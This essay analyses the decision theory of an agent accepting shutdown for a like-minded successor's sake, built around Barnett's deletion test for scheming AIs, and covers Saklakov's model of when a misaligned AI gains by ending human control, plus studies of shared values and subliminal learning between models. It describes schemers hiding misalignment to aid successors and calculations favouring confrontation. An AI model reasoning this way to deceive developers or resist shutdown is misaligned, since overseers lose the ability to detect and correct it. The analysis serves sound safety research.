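# Accepting death or shutdown on the chance that a future agent will share one's values

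## The question and the debate that raised it

An agent that cares about how the world goes after its own time may face being shut down or destroyed. It can resist, bargain, or accept, which here means letting it happen without doing either. One reason to accept is that a later agent may want the same things and carry on the work. People act on this reason when something connects the two agents, as when a founder trains a deputy. Acceptance is harder to justify when nothing ensures that the later agent will share the earlier one's values, because it then rests only on a probability. How large that probability has to be, and what other conditions have to hold, are questions in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. They came up in a debate about AI systems on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, but most of the reasoning applies to any agent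 with long-term aims.

### Survival as a means to a goal

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A doctor whose final goal is to rid a region of malaria may have no special wish to live long, but she has a reason to stay alive because she can't treat anyone once she is dead. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about machines in 2008. A robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play after somebody switches it off, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to prevent that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). He argued that an agent may put no final value on its own survival and still value it as a means under a fairly wide range of conditions, because the agent can usually do more for its goal if it survives.

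In *testing for scheming with model deletion*, Guive recounts how the same thought became a major part of the standard case for worrying about AI, quoting Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky calls resisting shutdown "a convergent instrumental strategy", meaning a step that helps with almost any goal. Guive adds that an AI has a stronger reason to object to deletion than to shutdown, because somebody may switch a dormant system back on, while deletion is permanent in all but highly unusual circumstances.

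Survival matters to such an agent only because of the difference it makes to the goal, so the agent has less reason to survive when others will pursue the goal anyway. If the doctor works in a team of forty who could divide her patients among them, her death would set the campaign back much less than if she worked alone. If her death somehow brought in two more doctors, her goal would count in favour of her dying.

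This holds only for some goals. Guive separates indexical preferences, whose satisfaction depends on who is involved, from non-indexical ones. His wish to get rich is indexical, because a stranger getting rich would not satisfy it. The wish that somebody discover a cure for cancer and distribute it widely is non-indexical. The stock example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible does not seem to care who makes them, so accepting shutdown could in principle serve its goal. An AI that wants to set its own reward signal to the maximum has to keep existing, because no successor can satisfy that wish for it. Some critics of Guive's argument had pointed to prisoners who accept death to protect their friends. He replies that care for one's friends is indexical, and that an AI facing deletion straight after training would have had no time to make any.

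Readers of the essay disagreed about how strongly an AI would be motivated to survive. One argued that the strong human aversion to dying is a quirk of our psychology, and that worker ants die for their sisters far more readily. Another replied that almost any long-term goal gives an agent an incentive to stop others from permanently deleting all of its copies. The first reader accepted that survival is useful for most goals but denied that this would make an AI as cautious about its life as humans are. The first reader seems right about this. Most long-term goals give an agent a reason to survive, but the strength of that reason depends on what the agent expects to happen if it doesn't.

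### Expected utility

Decision theorists compare options of this kind by their expected utility. For each option, they multiply the value the agent puts on every possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. The agent should choose the option with the largest sum.

Suppose a market trader has to pick a pitch for Saturday. In the open square she takes £400 if the day stays dry and £50 if it rains, and the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of a dry day. In the covered hall she takes £220 whatever the weather. Her expected takings in the square are 0.6 × £400 + 0.4 × £50 = £260, so she should choose the square, even though she will regret it on four Saturdays in ten. Money stands in here for how much she cares about each outcome. If taking only £50 left her unable to pay the rent, she would count the wet day as worse than the £50 figure implies.

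With only a 40 per cent chance of a dry day, the value of the square falls to £190 and the hall is the better choice. If a dry day in the square brought in £600, the same 40 per cent chance would make the square worth £270. Nobody can tell whether a 40 per cent chance is good enough without knowing the takings on each side, and the same is true of a 5 per cent chance or a much smaller one. The method also doesn't require the agent to be present at the outcome. Someone who leaves money to a hospital can put a value on helping patients she will never meet, and an agent that expects to be gone can put a value on what a later one achieves.

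### A test by threat of deletion

The debate began with a short LessWrong post about scheming by Matthew Barnett, where Guive says he first saw the idea of the test. Adapting a definition from a 2023 report by Joe Carlsmith, Guive defines a schemer as a model that understands and deliberately manipulates the process that updates its parameters, so that it can later obtain power and pursue long-term goals its developers did not want it to have. A schemer is therefore a kind of misaligned AI, meaning a system whose final goals differ from those its developers intended. Asking a model whether it is scheming reveals little, since a schemer and an honest system both have strong reason to deny it.

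Barnett proposed removing a scheming AI's reason to wait. Developers would take an AI that can plan far ahead and understands its own situation, and truthfully tell it that they are about to shut it down and delete every copy. An AI that had only been pretending to share their aims would have no later chance to drop the pretence, and its own goals would almost certainly go unfulfilled, so Barnett expected it to resist. If the AI accepted gracefully, he thought, the developers could rule out many of the theories on which AIs scheme by default, and could be somewhat more confident about later systems too.

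Barnett dealt with two objections in advance. The first was that resistance might be hopeless, so a schemer could accept shutdown simply because it had nothing to gain by resisting. Barnett therefore changed the offer so that the AI could either accept shutdown unconditionally or admit that it is misaligned and receive something in return, possibly including its continued existence. Decision theorists would treat the admission as the present option, meaning the best available alternative to acceptance. (Whether such deals are promising is a separate dispute, and Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes the matter as unclear.) The second objection was that the AI might lie because it suspected a test. Barnett thought this suspicion made no difference, because a schemer pretends only for the sake of some later benefit, and it gets none if it keeps pretending until it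 is deleted.

A commenter objected to that last step. The AI might think that if it accepts shutdown, people will keep using similar designs and training methods and eventually create another AI with values like its own. If it admits to being misaligned, that becomes much less likely. Silence would then benefit the AI after all, by improving the chance of a like-minded successor, a later agent whose aims overlap enough with the first agent's that the first would count the successor's success as good.

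Guive later set out the same reasoning in more detail, as an objection to his own version of the test. An AI's goals may depend mainly on its architecture, training data and hyperparameters (settings that developers fix before training). If the AI lets the experimenters delete it, they will take this as evidence that systems with those characteristics are safe and will build more of them. If they catch it trying to escape, they will draw the opposite conclusion. Guive considers the objection strong to the extent that the AI's goals are non-indexical, patient, tolerant of risk and predictable from its characteristics.

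The objection matters to the test because accepting deletion is evidence against scheming only to the extent that honest systems are more likely to accept it than schemers are. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest systems always accept deletion and one schemer in twenty does. An honest system is then twenty times as likely to accept as a schemer. If half of all schemers would accept for the sake of their successors, an honest system is only twice as likely to accept.

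### How small a chance is enough?

Barnett agreed that there was "a decent chance" the commenter was right, but he said this would greatly weaken a common argument for expecting AIs to be misaligned. According to that argument, AIs' goals are random draws from a very large space, and human values are such a narrow target that a draw will very probably miss them. But if similar training methods keep producing AIs with the same values, the goals are not random draws. Developers would then need a training process similar enough to the way humans acquire values to produce human-friendly ones, which Barnett thought was plausibly much easier.

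That inference is weaker than the rest of Barnett's case, because training could consistently give one AI after another the same unwanted goal. That would be enough for a schemer hoping for a successor that shares its goal. Barnett's optimism also requires that developers can detect what goals training is producing and correct them.

The commenter agreed that there was a downside but thought it was small. He argued that an AI that cares a great deal about long-term goals would not resist if it had even a small chance of a similar successor, and that mere ignorance about how training shapes goals could provide that chance. Barnett disagreed, calling it "extremely risky" to accept death on a very small chance that some future agent will share one's values, without a robust mechanism to make future agents share them. Such a mechanism, here called a transmission mechanism, makes later agents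 share an earlier agent's values more often than chance would. Without one, Barnett thought it clearly better for the AI to make the deal.

Barnett offered as a human parallel the tiny chance that somebody will one day revive him by reconstructing his identity from digital records. He would base almost none of his decisions on that chance. The commenter took the prospect seriously enough, and feared it enough, to leave a genome-sequencing kit unused on his desk. He wondered whether Barnett did not count a reconstruction as the same person, like people who would refuse to enter a teleporter that scans the traveller, destroys the body and builds a copy elsewhere. Barnett replied that he would happily use the teleporter and could accept that a model trained on his data was him. He doubted only that the public record contained enough information about him, and he was much more sympathetic to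 the idea once the data included his private logs and, eventually, his frozen brain.

His answer makes the parallel less useful to him. Developers who build another AI by the same method have complete instructions, so they do not have to reconstruct it from fragments, but they may have no assurance that the method will produce the same values again. The AI also needs less than Barnett would, since it can be satisfied by a successor that shares its aims, even if that successor is a different individual.

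The commenter then put a number on the chance, 5 per cent, and wrote down a comparison. Let U be the value the AI places on the later creation of another AI with similar values, V the value of the reward for admitting misalignment, and q the probability that the humans keep their promise to pay it. Acceptance comes out ahead if

0.05 × U > q × V

and the commenter found this "quite plausible". He did not claim that the AI would certainly accept, only that 5 per cent was enough to make its decision unclear. Nor did he suppose that it would work through the sum explicitly, since looser reasoning could have the same effect.

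If the AI thinks the humans are as likely as not to keep their word, acceptance is the better choice when the reward is worth less than a tenth as much as a successor. If it thinks they are 90 per cent likely to keep it, the reward has to be worth less than about an eighteenth as much. An AI with very large ambitions might well value a modest payment that little. But the comparison favours acceptance too much, because it omits the chance of a successor after a deal. The commenter says an admission makes a successor much less likely, which still leaves some chance of one, and the right-hand side of the inequality should include it.

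### Random draws and reused methods

The commenter asked Barnett for his own estimates. Barnett replied with a distinction instead, to explain how he could call the same chance both "decent" and "tiny". He had two claims in mind:

- AI goals are in effect random draws from a large space, and an AI will accept shutdown because there is still some chance, however small, that a future draw will match its own goals.
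- An AI will accept shutdown because humans may use similar training methods again and so produce an AI with the same values.

Barnett found the second claim much more plausible. He applied the phrase "extremely risky" to the first, which he thought worth attacking because many people picture AI goals as random draws. Those people cannot easily explain a schemer's silence by its hopes for a successor. Anyone who uses the second claim to explain it has to give up that picture and some of the narrow-target argument.

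The commenter's last answer was that the AI does not know whether goals are random draws. Even if they are, an AI could be unsure of this and give a 5 per cent chance that people will use similar methods and build an AI that shares its values. He set aside the additional chance of a match by pure luck as tiny. If a random draw matched once in a billion times, adding it would leave the total at about 5 per cent, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the AI's belief about training.

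This answers the charge that the AI would be relying on luck, but Barnett had asked for a robust mechanism, and the commenter offered only a 5 per cent chance that one exists. An agent that maximises expected utility can act on such a chance if enough is at stake. Neither man gave evidence for the 5 per cent, which the commenter had put forward only "to be concrete", or said how much a successor would be worth to the AI compared with the reward.

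## How the probability, the successor's worth and the present option combine

If the commenter's inequality allows for a successor after a deal, accepting death or shutdown should be credited only with the increase it brings in the chance of a successor.

### The condition for acceptance

Give the value zero to a world in which the agent has gone, the present option has paid nothing and no like-minded successor arises. If the agent accepts, it has a probability p_a of a successor worth U, so acceptance has an expected utility of p_a × U. If it takes the present option, it has a probability q of gaining V and a probability p_b of a successor. Suppose that the two values simply add up, so that a successor is worth U to the agent whether or not it has also gained V. The present option then has an expected utility of q × V + p_b × U, and acceptance is the better choice when

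p_a × U > q × V + p_b × U

or, after subtracting p_b × U from both sides, when

(p_a − p_b) × U > q × V

The left-hand side is what the agent can expect to gain through successors by accepting, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to lose by giving up the present option. Because p_b is an average over the cases in which the option succeeds and those in which it fails, the condition holds even if a successor is much more likely in some of those cases than in others.

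Suppose that the chance of a successor is 5 per cent if the agent accepts and 1 per cent if it takes the present option, that a successor is worth 100 units, and that the option succeeds half the time. Accepting raises the expected worth of a successor by 0.04 × 100 = 4 units. If the option's success is worth 5 units, its expected worth is 2.5 and the agent should accept. If success is worth 20, the option's expected worth is 10 and the agent should take it. The two choices are equally good when success is worth 8. The original inequality, which omits p_b, makes them equal at 10, so it wrongly favours accepting when success is worth between 8 and 10. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of V to U affects the choice.

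Now suppose the chance of a successor is 5 per cent whether or not the agent accepts. The left-hand side falls to zero, so any option with a positive expected payment beats acceptance, even if a successor is worth a million.

| p_b | V | Acceptance (p_a × U) | Present option (p_b × U + q × V) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | Acceptance |
| 0.01 | 20 | 5 | 1 + 10 = 11 | Present option |
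| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 | Present option |
| 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Present option |

The chance of a successor gives an agent a reason to accept death or shutdown only if accepting raises that chance. A woman campaigning to reopen a closed railway may think it quite likely that somebody will reopen the line within fifty years, but that gives her no reason to stop unless stopping would make it more likely. An agent that puts the chance of a successor at 90 per cent whatever it does likewise gains nothing by accepting. If it thinks accepting would raise the chance from zero to 1 per cent, it may have a good reason to accept, if it values a successor highly enough.

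The difference can also be negative, because an agent that survives may be able to teach or build successors of its own. In that case p_b is larger than p_a, and acceptance is worse than survival even if survival has no other value.

### What the terms include

V measures how much the present option does for the agent's final goals. If the agent wants to survive only as a means, V includes nothing for survival itself. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) defines this kind of agent formally. When two states of the world differ only in whether the agent is still operating, the difference in their utility must always equal the difference in how far they achieve its goal. An agent that also enjoys being alive has to add something to V. In the example with a payment of 5, an extra 4 units for survival would raise the option's expected worth from 2.5 to 4.5, and acceptance would no longer be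 the better choice.

The ratio of V to U depends heavily on how ambitious the agent is. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a model that could make a dozen paperclips now or give them up for a small probability of taking part in an AI takeover later. Carlsmith thinks waiting is unlikely to be worthwhile if the model has only a modest further interest in a takeover. The later chance becomes more attractive the more the model's goals would benefit from very large amounts of power.

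Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in the sum. Causal decision theory counts only what the agent's choice causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence for, including how similar agents are likely to choose. Functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may share, and it often agrees with evidential theory. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) illustrates the difference with AI systems that have their own shutdown as a goal. On the evidential and functional theories, such a system may have reason to help similar systems shut down, because its helping them is good evidence that they will help it. Causal theory gives it no such reason, since its help doesn't cause anyone to help it.

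The same disagreement can decide whether an agent should accept. A developer might run a hundred copies of one agent and reuse the design only if nearly all of them accept shutdown. A single copy has very little influence, so p_a − p_b might be 0.001 on the causal reading. But if the copies nearly always choose alike, one copy's acceptance is good evidence that the others will accept too, and the difference might be 0.04 on the evidential reading. With U at 100, accepting gains 0.1 units on the causal reading and 4 on the evidential one, compared with 2.5 for a present option that has a 50% chance of yielding 5 units. An evidential reasoner would have to adjust q and V in the same way, because copies that choose alike would all claim the present option's benefit at once.

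### When the agent's own success rules out a successor

Sometimes the present agent and a successor can't both hold the same position. Suppose a museum director's contract is ending and she can apply to renew it. The board will agree with probability q, and another term would be worth V to her aims for the museum. If the board refuses or she doesn't apply, it will appoint someone else, who will share her aims with probability p. A like-minded successor would be worth U to those aims.

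If she steps aside, p_a = p. If she applies, a successor can arise only when the board turns her down, so p_b = (1 − q) × p. The difference between the two is q × p, and she should step aside when

q × p × U > q × V

that is, when

p × U > V

Her chance of renewal drops out of the comparison because, if the board turns her down, she is where she would have been without applying. If the board renews her, she exchanges a chance p of a like-minded director for a further term of her own.

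If she thinks a like-minded director would do exactly as well as she would, U equals V, and she should apply unless she is certain that the board would choose such a person. With p at 5 per cent, a like-minded director would have to be worth more than twenty times as much as her own further term to justify not applying. The running example's figures, with U at 100 and V at 5, favour acceptance less here. Acceptance was better there, by 4 to 2.5, when the present option left a 1 per cent chance of a successor. In the museum, an application with an even chance of success leaves a 2.5 per cent chance, and the two choices tie.

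This result depends on a failed application doing no harm. Suppose instead that applying antagonises the board, and that after a refusal the chance of a like-minded appointment is only 1 per cent. Then p_b falls to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and stepping aside is better whenever her own term is worth less than 9. Her chance of renewal matters again, because a failed application now makes a like-minded successor less likely.

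### When one success is enough

Some goals need only one success. A chemist who wants the world to have a cure for a disease gains nothing more toward that goal from a second discovery of the cure. For an agent with such a goal, the two values can no longer simply be added. Let U be the value of anyone achieving the goal, q the chance that the agent achieves it through the present option, and p the chance that a like-minded successor arises and achieves it.

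Acceptance is worth p × U. With the present option, the agent succeeds with probability q, and if it fails there is still a chance p that a successor will succeed. The total is

q × U + (1 − q) × p × U = p × U + q × (1 − p) × U

so the option adds q × (1 − p) × U to what acceptance offers. A small p hardly reduces this amount. With p at 5 per cent, q at 50 per cent and U at 100, the option adds 47.5 units, and it would add 50 if there were no hope of a successor at all. The agent should accept only if taking the option would cost it more than 47.5 units in other ways. Even an option with a 2 per cent chance of success adds 1.9 units, so the agent should take it if it costs nothing.

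The formula treats the two chances as independent, but they may not be, since a cure that is too hard for one chemist may be too hard for the next. This makes little difference when p is small. If a successor could succeed only where the agent would have succeeded, the option would add 45 units instead of 47.5.

The most likely drawback of the present option is that it damages the successor's prospects, as when an AI admits to being misaligned and its developers change their methods. Suppose that a failed attempt lowers the chance of a successor from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, the present option achieves the goal with probability q + (1 − q) × 0.01. Acceptance is better only if this is below 0.05, which requires q to be less than about 4 per cent. An attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success is therefore well worth making, even though failure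 would cut the chance of a successor by four-fifths.

If p is 95 per cent, however, an option with an even chance of success adds only 2.5 units, and a fairly small drawback can outweigh it. Mao concludes that an agent with no wish to survive for its own sake is nearly indifferent to its continuation when its future contributions are uncertain or replaceable. This holds for replaceable contributions if the replacement is close to certain. But uncertainty alone does not make the agent nearly indifferent, because an even chance of something worth 100 is still worth 50.

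### Outcomes worse than nothing

So far the worst outcome has been a world with no successor and no payment, but an agent may fear something worse. Its end could make room for another agent with opposed aims, which would undo its work. Write n_a for the chance of an opposed successor if the agent accepts, n_b for the chance if it takes the present option, and D for the damage. Where values add up, the condition for acceptance becomes

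(p_a − p_b) × U − (n_a − n_b) × D > q × V

Developers reassured by one AI's acceptance might build more systems of every kind. This could raise the chance of a like-minded successor from 1 to 5 per cent, as before, but also raise the chance of an opposed one from 8 to 10 per cent. If an opposed successor would do as much harm as a like-minded one would do good, the added risk reduces the expected gain from acceptance from 4 units to 2. That is less than the 2.5 units the agent could expect from an option with a 50 per cent chance of yielding 5. If an opposed successor were equally likely whether or not the agent accepted, that risk would not affect the choice.

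The present option can also turn out badly. An option worth 20 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected worth of 10, well above that of acceptance. If failure leaves the agent worse off by 15, the expected worth falls to 2.5, and acceptance is again the better choice.

When outcomes can be losses as well as gains, it is easy to set the zero point wrongly. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves and maximises its expected reward. They defined death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and proved that this is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of zero for ever. The agent avoids any action that leads to certain death if the rewards of life are positive, but takes such an action whenever it can if its designers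 shift the scale until every reward is negative. Subtracting the same amount from every outcome normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but this shift lowers the value of living while death stays at zero. Martin and colleagues point out that designers can avoid the problem by modelling death explicitly and choosing its reward.

### What Saklakov's model leaves out

The same zero appears in a recent formal model of an AI facing shutdown. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a misaligned AI would do better to end human control than to stay under it. The model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards on the way. The AI earns a reward r at every time step while it operates. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where the discount factor γ is a number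 below 1 that measures patience. Under human control, the AI runs a risk s of permanent shutdown at each step. (Saklakov writes this risk as p, but it has nothing to do with the chance of a successor.) The alternative, which Saklakov calls confrontation, appears only as a payoff. It costs C once, always succeeds and removes the risk for good. The two choices are worth

staying under control: r / (1 − γ(1 − s))

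confronting: −C + γr / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, staying is worth about 50.25 steps' reward, and confronting is worth 99 minus the reward lost by confronting. Confronting is better if that loss is less than 48.75 steps' reward. For an AI that discounts future reward more heavily, with γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, the limit is about 3.7. With γ at 0.5 and an even chance of shutdown at every step, confronting is not better even if it loses no reward.

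Saklakov sets the AI's reward at zero forever after shutdown. This suits an AI that wants only its own reward. For an AI that cares about what later agents achieve, the assumption makes every successor worthless and so sets the left-hand side of the acceptance condition to zero. The model therefore can't show whether such an AI should accept shutdown for the sake of a successor.

The missing value is easy to restore. Let S be the expected value that the AI places on the world at the moment of shutdown, which is p_a × U if a like-minded successor is all it hopes for. Staying under control is then worth

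(r + γ × s × S) / (1 − γ(1 − s))

For the patient AI with a 1 per cent risk, each unit of S adds about half a unit to the value of staying, because shutdown may come late or in effect never. Suppose that confronting forfeits one step's reward and leaves no chance of a successor. With S at zero, the AI gains nearly 48 steps' reward by confronting, so staying becomes the better choice once S exceeds about 96. If the chance of a successor is 5 per cent, the successor has to be worth about 1,920 steps' reward for S to reach that level. The AI values its own endless, risk-free operation at 100, so it should stay under control only if a successor is worth about nineteen times as much to it. The museum director needed a factor of twenty for much the same reason, since confrontation always succeeds in this model and so rules out a successor. An AI that values a successor about as much as itself would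 still confront, so Saklakov's answer still holds for that AI after the correction.

This result also depends on confrontation being certain to succeed. If failure led straight to shutdown, and the AI expected nothing of value afterwards, confrontation would be the better option for the patient AI only if its chance of success were above about 52 per cent.

Saklakov also describes a game between the AI and its human overseers, in which an AI that has cooperated gets zero if the humans shut it down. Saklakov therefore argues that an AI expecting shutdown has no reason to cooperate. If S is positive, the cooperative AI gets S instead of zero, which may be more than it could expect from a conflict. Saklakov relies on alignment and outside constraints to make confrontation unattractive, but a large enough S would also make it unattractive to a misaligned AI.

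The most general claim in Saklakov's model is that an AI should avoid shutdown under almost all reward functions, meaning almost all ways of assigning rewards to states. Saklakov takes this from theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, and sets aside the exceptions as pathological. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Turner's model represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, with its own reward, which need not be zero. In one of Thorstad's examples, the agent gets 3 in the shutdown state and at most 2 anywhere else, so it chooses shutdown. If the 3 is swapped with a lower reward elsewhere, the agent goes there instead. In the form that Thorstad presents, the theorems show that at least as many of these rearrangements favour the choice with more options as favour shutdown, which is weaker than "almost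 all". Thorstad objects that counting rearrangements reveals little about any particular agent, because an agent acts on the values it actually has. An agent that hopes for a valuable successor may put a high value on the state after shutdown, and its reasons are not pathological.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley makes six assumptions, one of which is that the agent does not mind tampering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, the agent reliably tries to prevent the pressing if it prefers the future it predicts without shutdown, and presses the button itself if it prefers the future it predicts with shutdown. The theorem leaves open how much the agent values the future after shutdown, which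 can include a successor. The future without shutdown can include whatever the present option offers. An agent that strictly prefers accepting shutdown to taking the present option would therefore press the button itself.

Thorstad adds that a human request to shut down can change the agent's estimates before it chooses, because the request is evidence that continuing may lead to catastrophe. If the agent cares about such outcomes, this evidence lowers its estimate of the value of continuing, perhaps to below zero, and shutdown may then be better even with no chance of a successor. An agent that does not care about them has no such reason to revise that estimate, so its choice still depends on how much accepting shutdown raises the chance of a successor and what that successor would be worth.

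## How likely a later agent is to share the values

The commenter on LessWrong gave no evidence for his 5 per cent estimate. An agent making its own estimate has to consider how later agents will get their values. A match would be a coincidence if each new agent's goals are drawn at random, but it may be quite likely if the causes that gave the agent its goals will also act on later agents.

### Counting the possible goals

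A counting argument concludes that an outcome is improbable because it has so many alternatives. For example, if a lottery has a million tickets and one prize, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The narrow-target argument, which Barnett attacked, applies the same reasoning to AIs' goals. Joe Carlsmith makes a cautious version of the argument in *Scheming AIs*. He gives scheming substantial weight because so many different goals would lead a model to scheme, but he doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely.

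The same reasoning applies to an agent that hopes a successor will share its values. If training picks one of a million goals at random, the next system has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing the agent's goal, whatever that goal is.

The probability that a later agent shares one's values depends on how the possible goals are listed. Philosophers of probability illustrate the problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimetre. But if every volume up to the maximum of 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, only one cube in eight is smaller than 1 cubic centimetre. These are the same small cubes, and someone who knows nothing about the factory has no reason to prefer either answer. Goals present the same problem because there is no obvious measure (a rule for weighting possibilities)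 for them. A list could count making paperclips as one goal, or as thousands if it distinguished paperclips by the thickness of their wire.

Defenders of counting arguments reply that human-friendly goals are a tiny fraction of possible goals on any reasonable measure, unless someone builds a preference for them into the measure. Critics answer that training does favor some goals over others. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that a similar count would wrongly predict that neural networks fail on new cases. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new cases than succeed, yet trained networks often succeed.

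A later agent is likely to share an agent's goal if training favours that goal, whether or not it is human-friendly. Suppose training produces one particular goal 30 per cent of the time and spreads the other 70 per cent evenly over a million others. A system with the favoured goal then has a 30 per cent chance that the next system shares it, while a system with any other goal has less than one chance in a million. The average chance that two systems match is the sum of the squared probabilities of the goals, which is about 9 per cent in this example. That chance depends much more on how evenly training spreads its results than on how many goals are possible.

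### Many draws

A small chance on each draw can add up over many draws. If each of n later agents independently has a probability p of sharing the first agent's values, the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one match is about 9.5 per cent in a thousand draws and about 63 per cent in ten thousand. If p is one in a billion, the chance in a thousand draws is about one in a million, and reaching the commenter's 5 per cent would take about 51 million draws. If a company runs a million copies of one model, they count as a single draw because they all come from the same training.

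Later agents' goals may also be correlated. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one in ten chance that each later agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 probability of sharing its goal, and a nine in ten chance that none can share it. The average probability per later agent is still 1 in 10,000, but a thousand of them give only a 6.3 per cent chance of at least one match, because in nine cases out of ten the extra agents make no difference. If all later agents were certain to have the same goal as each other, a thousand would be no more likely to include a match than one.

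Even a high overall chance that some later agent will share its values may give an agent little reason to accept death or shutdown, because developers would train most of those later agents anyway. Suppose they would train 1,000 more systems if the agent took the present option and 1,200 if it accepted. If each system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing the agent's values, accepting would raise the chance of at least one match by only 1.8 percentage points, from 9.5 to 11.3 per cent.

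### Do different models want the same things?

Companies now make AI systems in similar ways, so random draws describe the process poorly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from overlapping collections of text, have similar architectures and go through similar further training. In 2023 Carlsmith described one possible consequence of such similarities, in which misaligned AIs have similar enough values by default that each would support a takeover by others, even if its own goals did not survive training and the others gave it nothing in return. Researchers have since measured how similar different models' preferences are.

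Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From each model's choices, they calculated a utility for every outcome. More capable models, as judged by a standard test of knowledge, had more similar utilities, even across model families. The researchers hypothesize that this is because their training text overlaps.

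Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found even closer agreement among ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that expressed different basic values, such as security or benevolence, and recorded how often each model chose each of ten values. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, where 1 means two profiles rise and fall exactly together. Correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

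Part of this contrast comes from the method, which left the human profiles much more affected by chance. Nearly all the models answered every question in five different wordings, whereas each person answered about 110 questions and gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69 per cent of the time. The average model profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average human one, so the models agreed on something close to what people choose on average. Developers want models to have ordinary human values, and their success in producing those values is weak evidence that an unwanted goal would recur.

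Models agree less when they have to act on their choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then start on their choice. When the researchers ranked ten types of question by how much each model liked answering them, the typical correlation between two models was about 0.79. For nine sectors of paid work it was only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models showed almost no agreement. When free to choose a subject, the models wrote similar essays, 84 per cent of which were classed as contemplative, but their activities differed when they also had tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that every model they tested disliked financial risk, but the strength of that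 dislike varied between companies.

A single model's preferences can also change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no such setting. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5 across settings. Choices about human lives and the model's own preservation were among the least stable.

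Such preferences also may not motivate the models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that models did not write better essays when a preferred outcome was at stake. A later model might therefore share an earlier model's preferences and still do little to act on them.

Given these studies, a later language model will probably share many of an earlier one's broad preferences. The studies are much weaker evidence that it will share an unusual aim, because two models can agree on 499 outcomes out of 500 and still differ on the one that matters most to the earlier model. A schemer whose goals its developers would reject has this kind of unusual aim.

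### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also acquire another model's traits by learning from it. Companies often train one model, the student, on material produced by another, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a teacher that strongly preferred a certain animal could pass on that preference through data that never mentioned the animal, such as sequences of numbers. They found no such transfer between models whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, started at different random values. They argued that when teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways too.

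Barnett had asked for a robust mechanism, and this one would qualify if it worked reliably beyond close copies. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how far beyond them it works in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained small language models to favour an animal, had them produce number sequences, and trained student models on those numbers. Control students learned from the numbers of a model with no such preference. The researchers then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much the probability had shifted in those students.

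| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can occur between models that don't share starting weights, but it is usually slight when the models were trained differently. The largest rise among pairs that differed in both starting weights and data order was 61 points.

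Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than a sample of its output. In the main comparison, every student picked up some of the preference, and students that used the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. The preference also passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But much of the transfer came through the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing the animal names greatly reduced transfer and almost eliminated it between two models of different sizes. Students in this setting could learn the preference fairly directly, even though the text they were given contained no animals.

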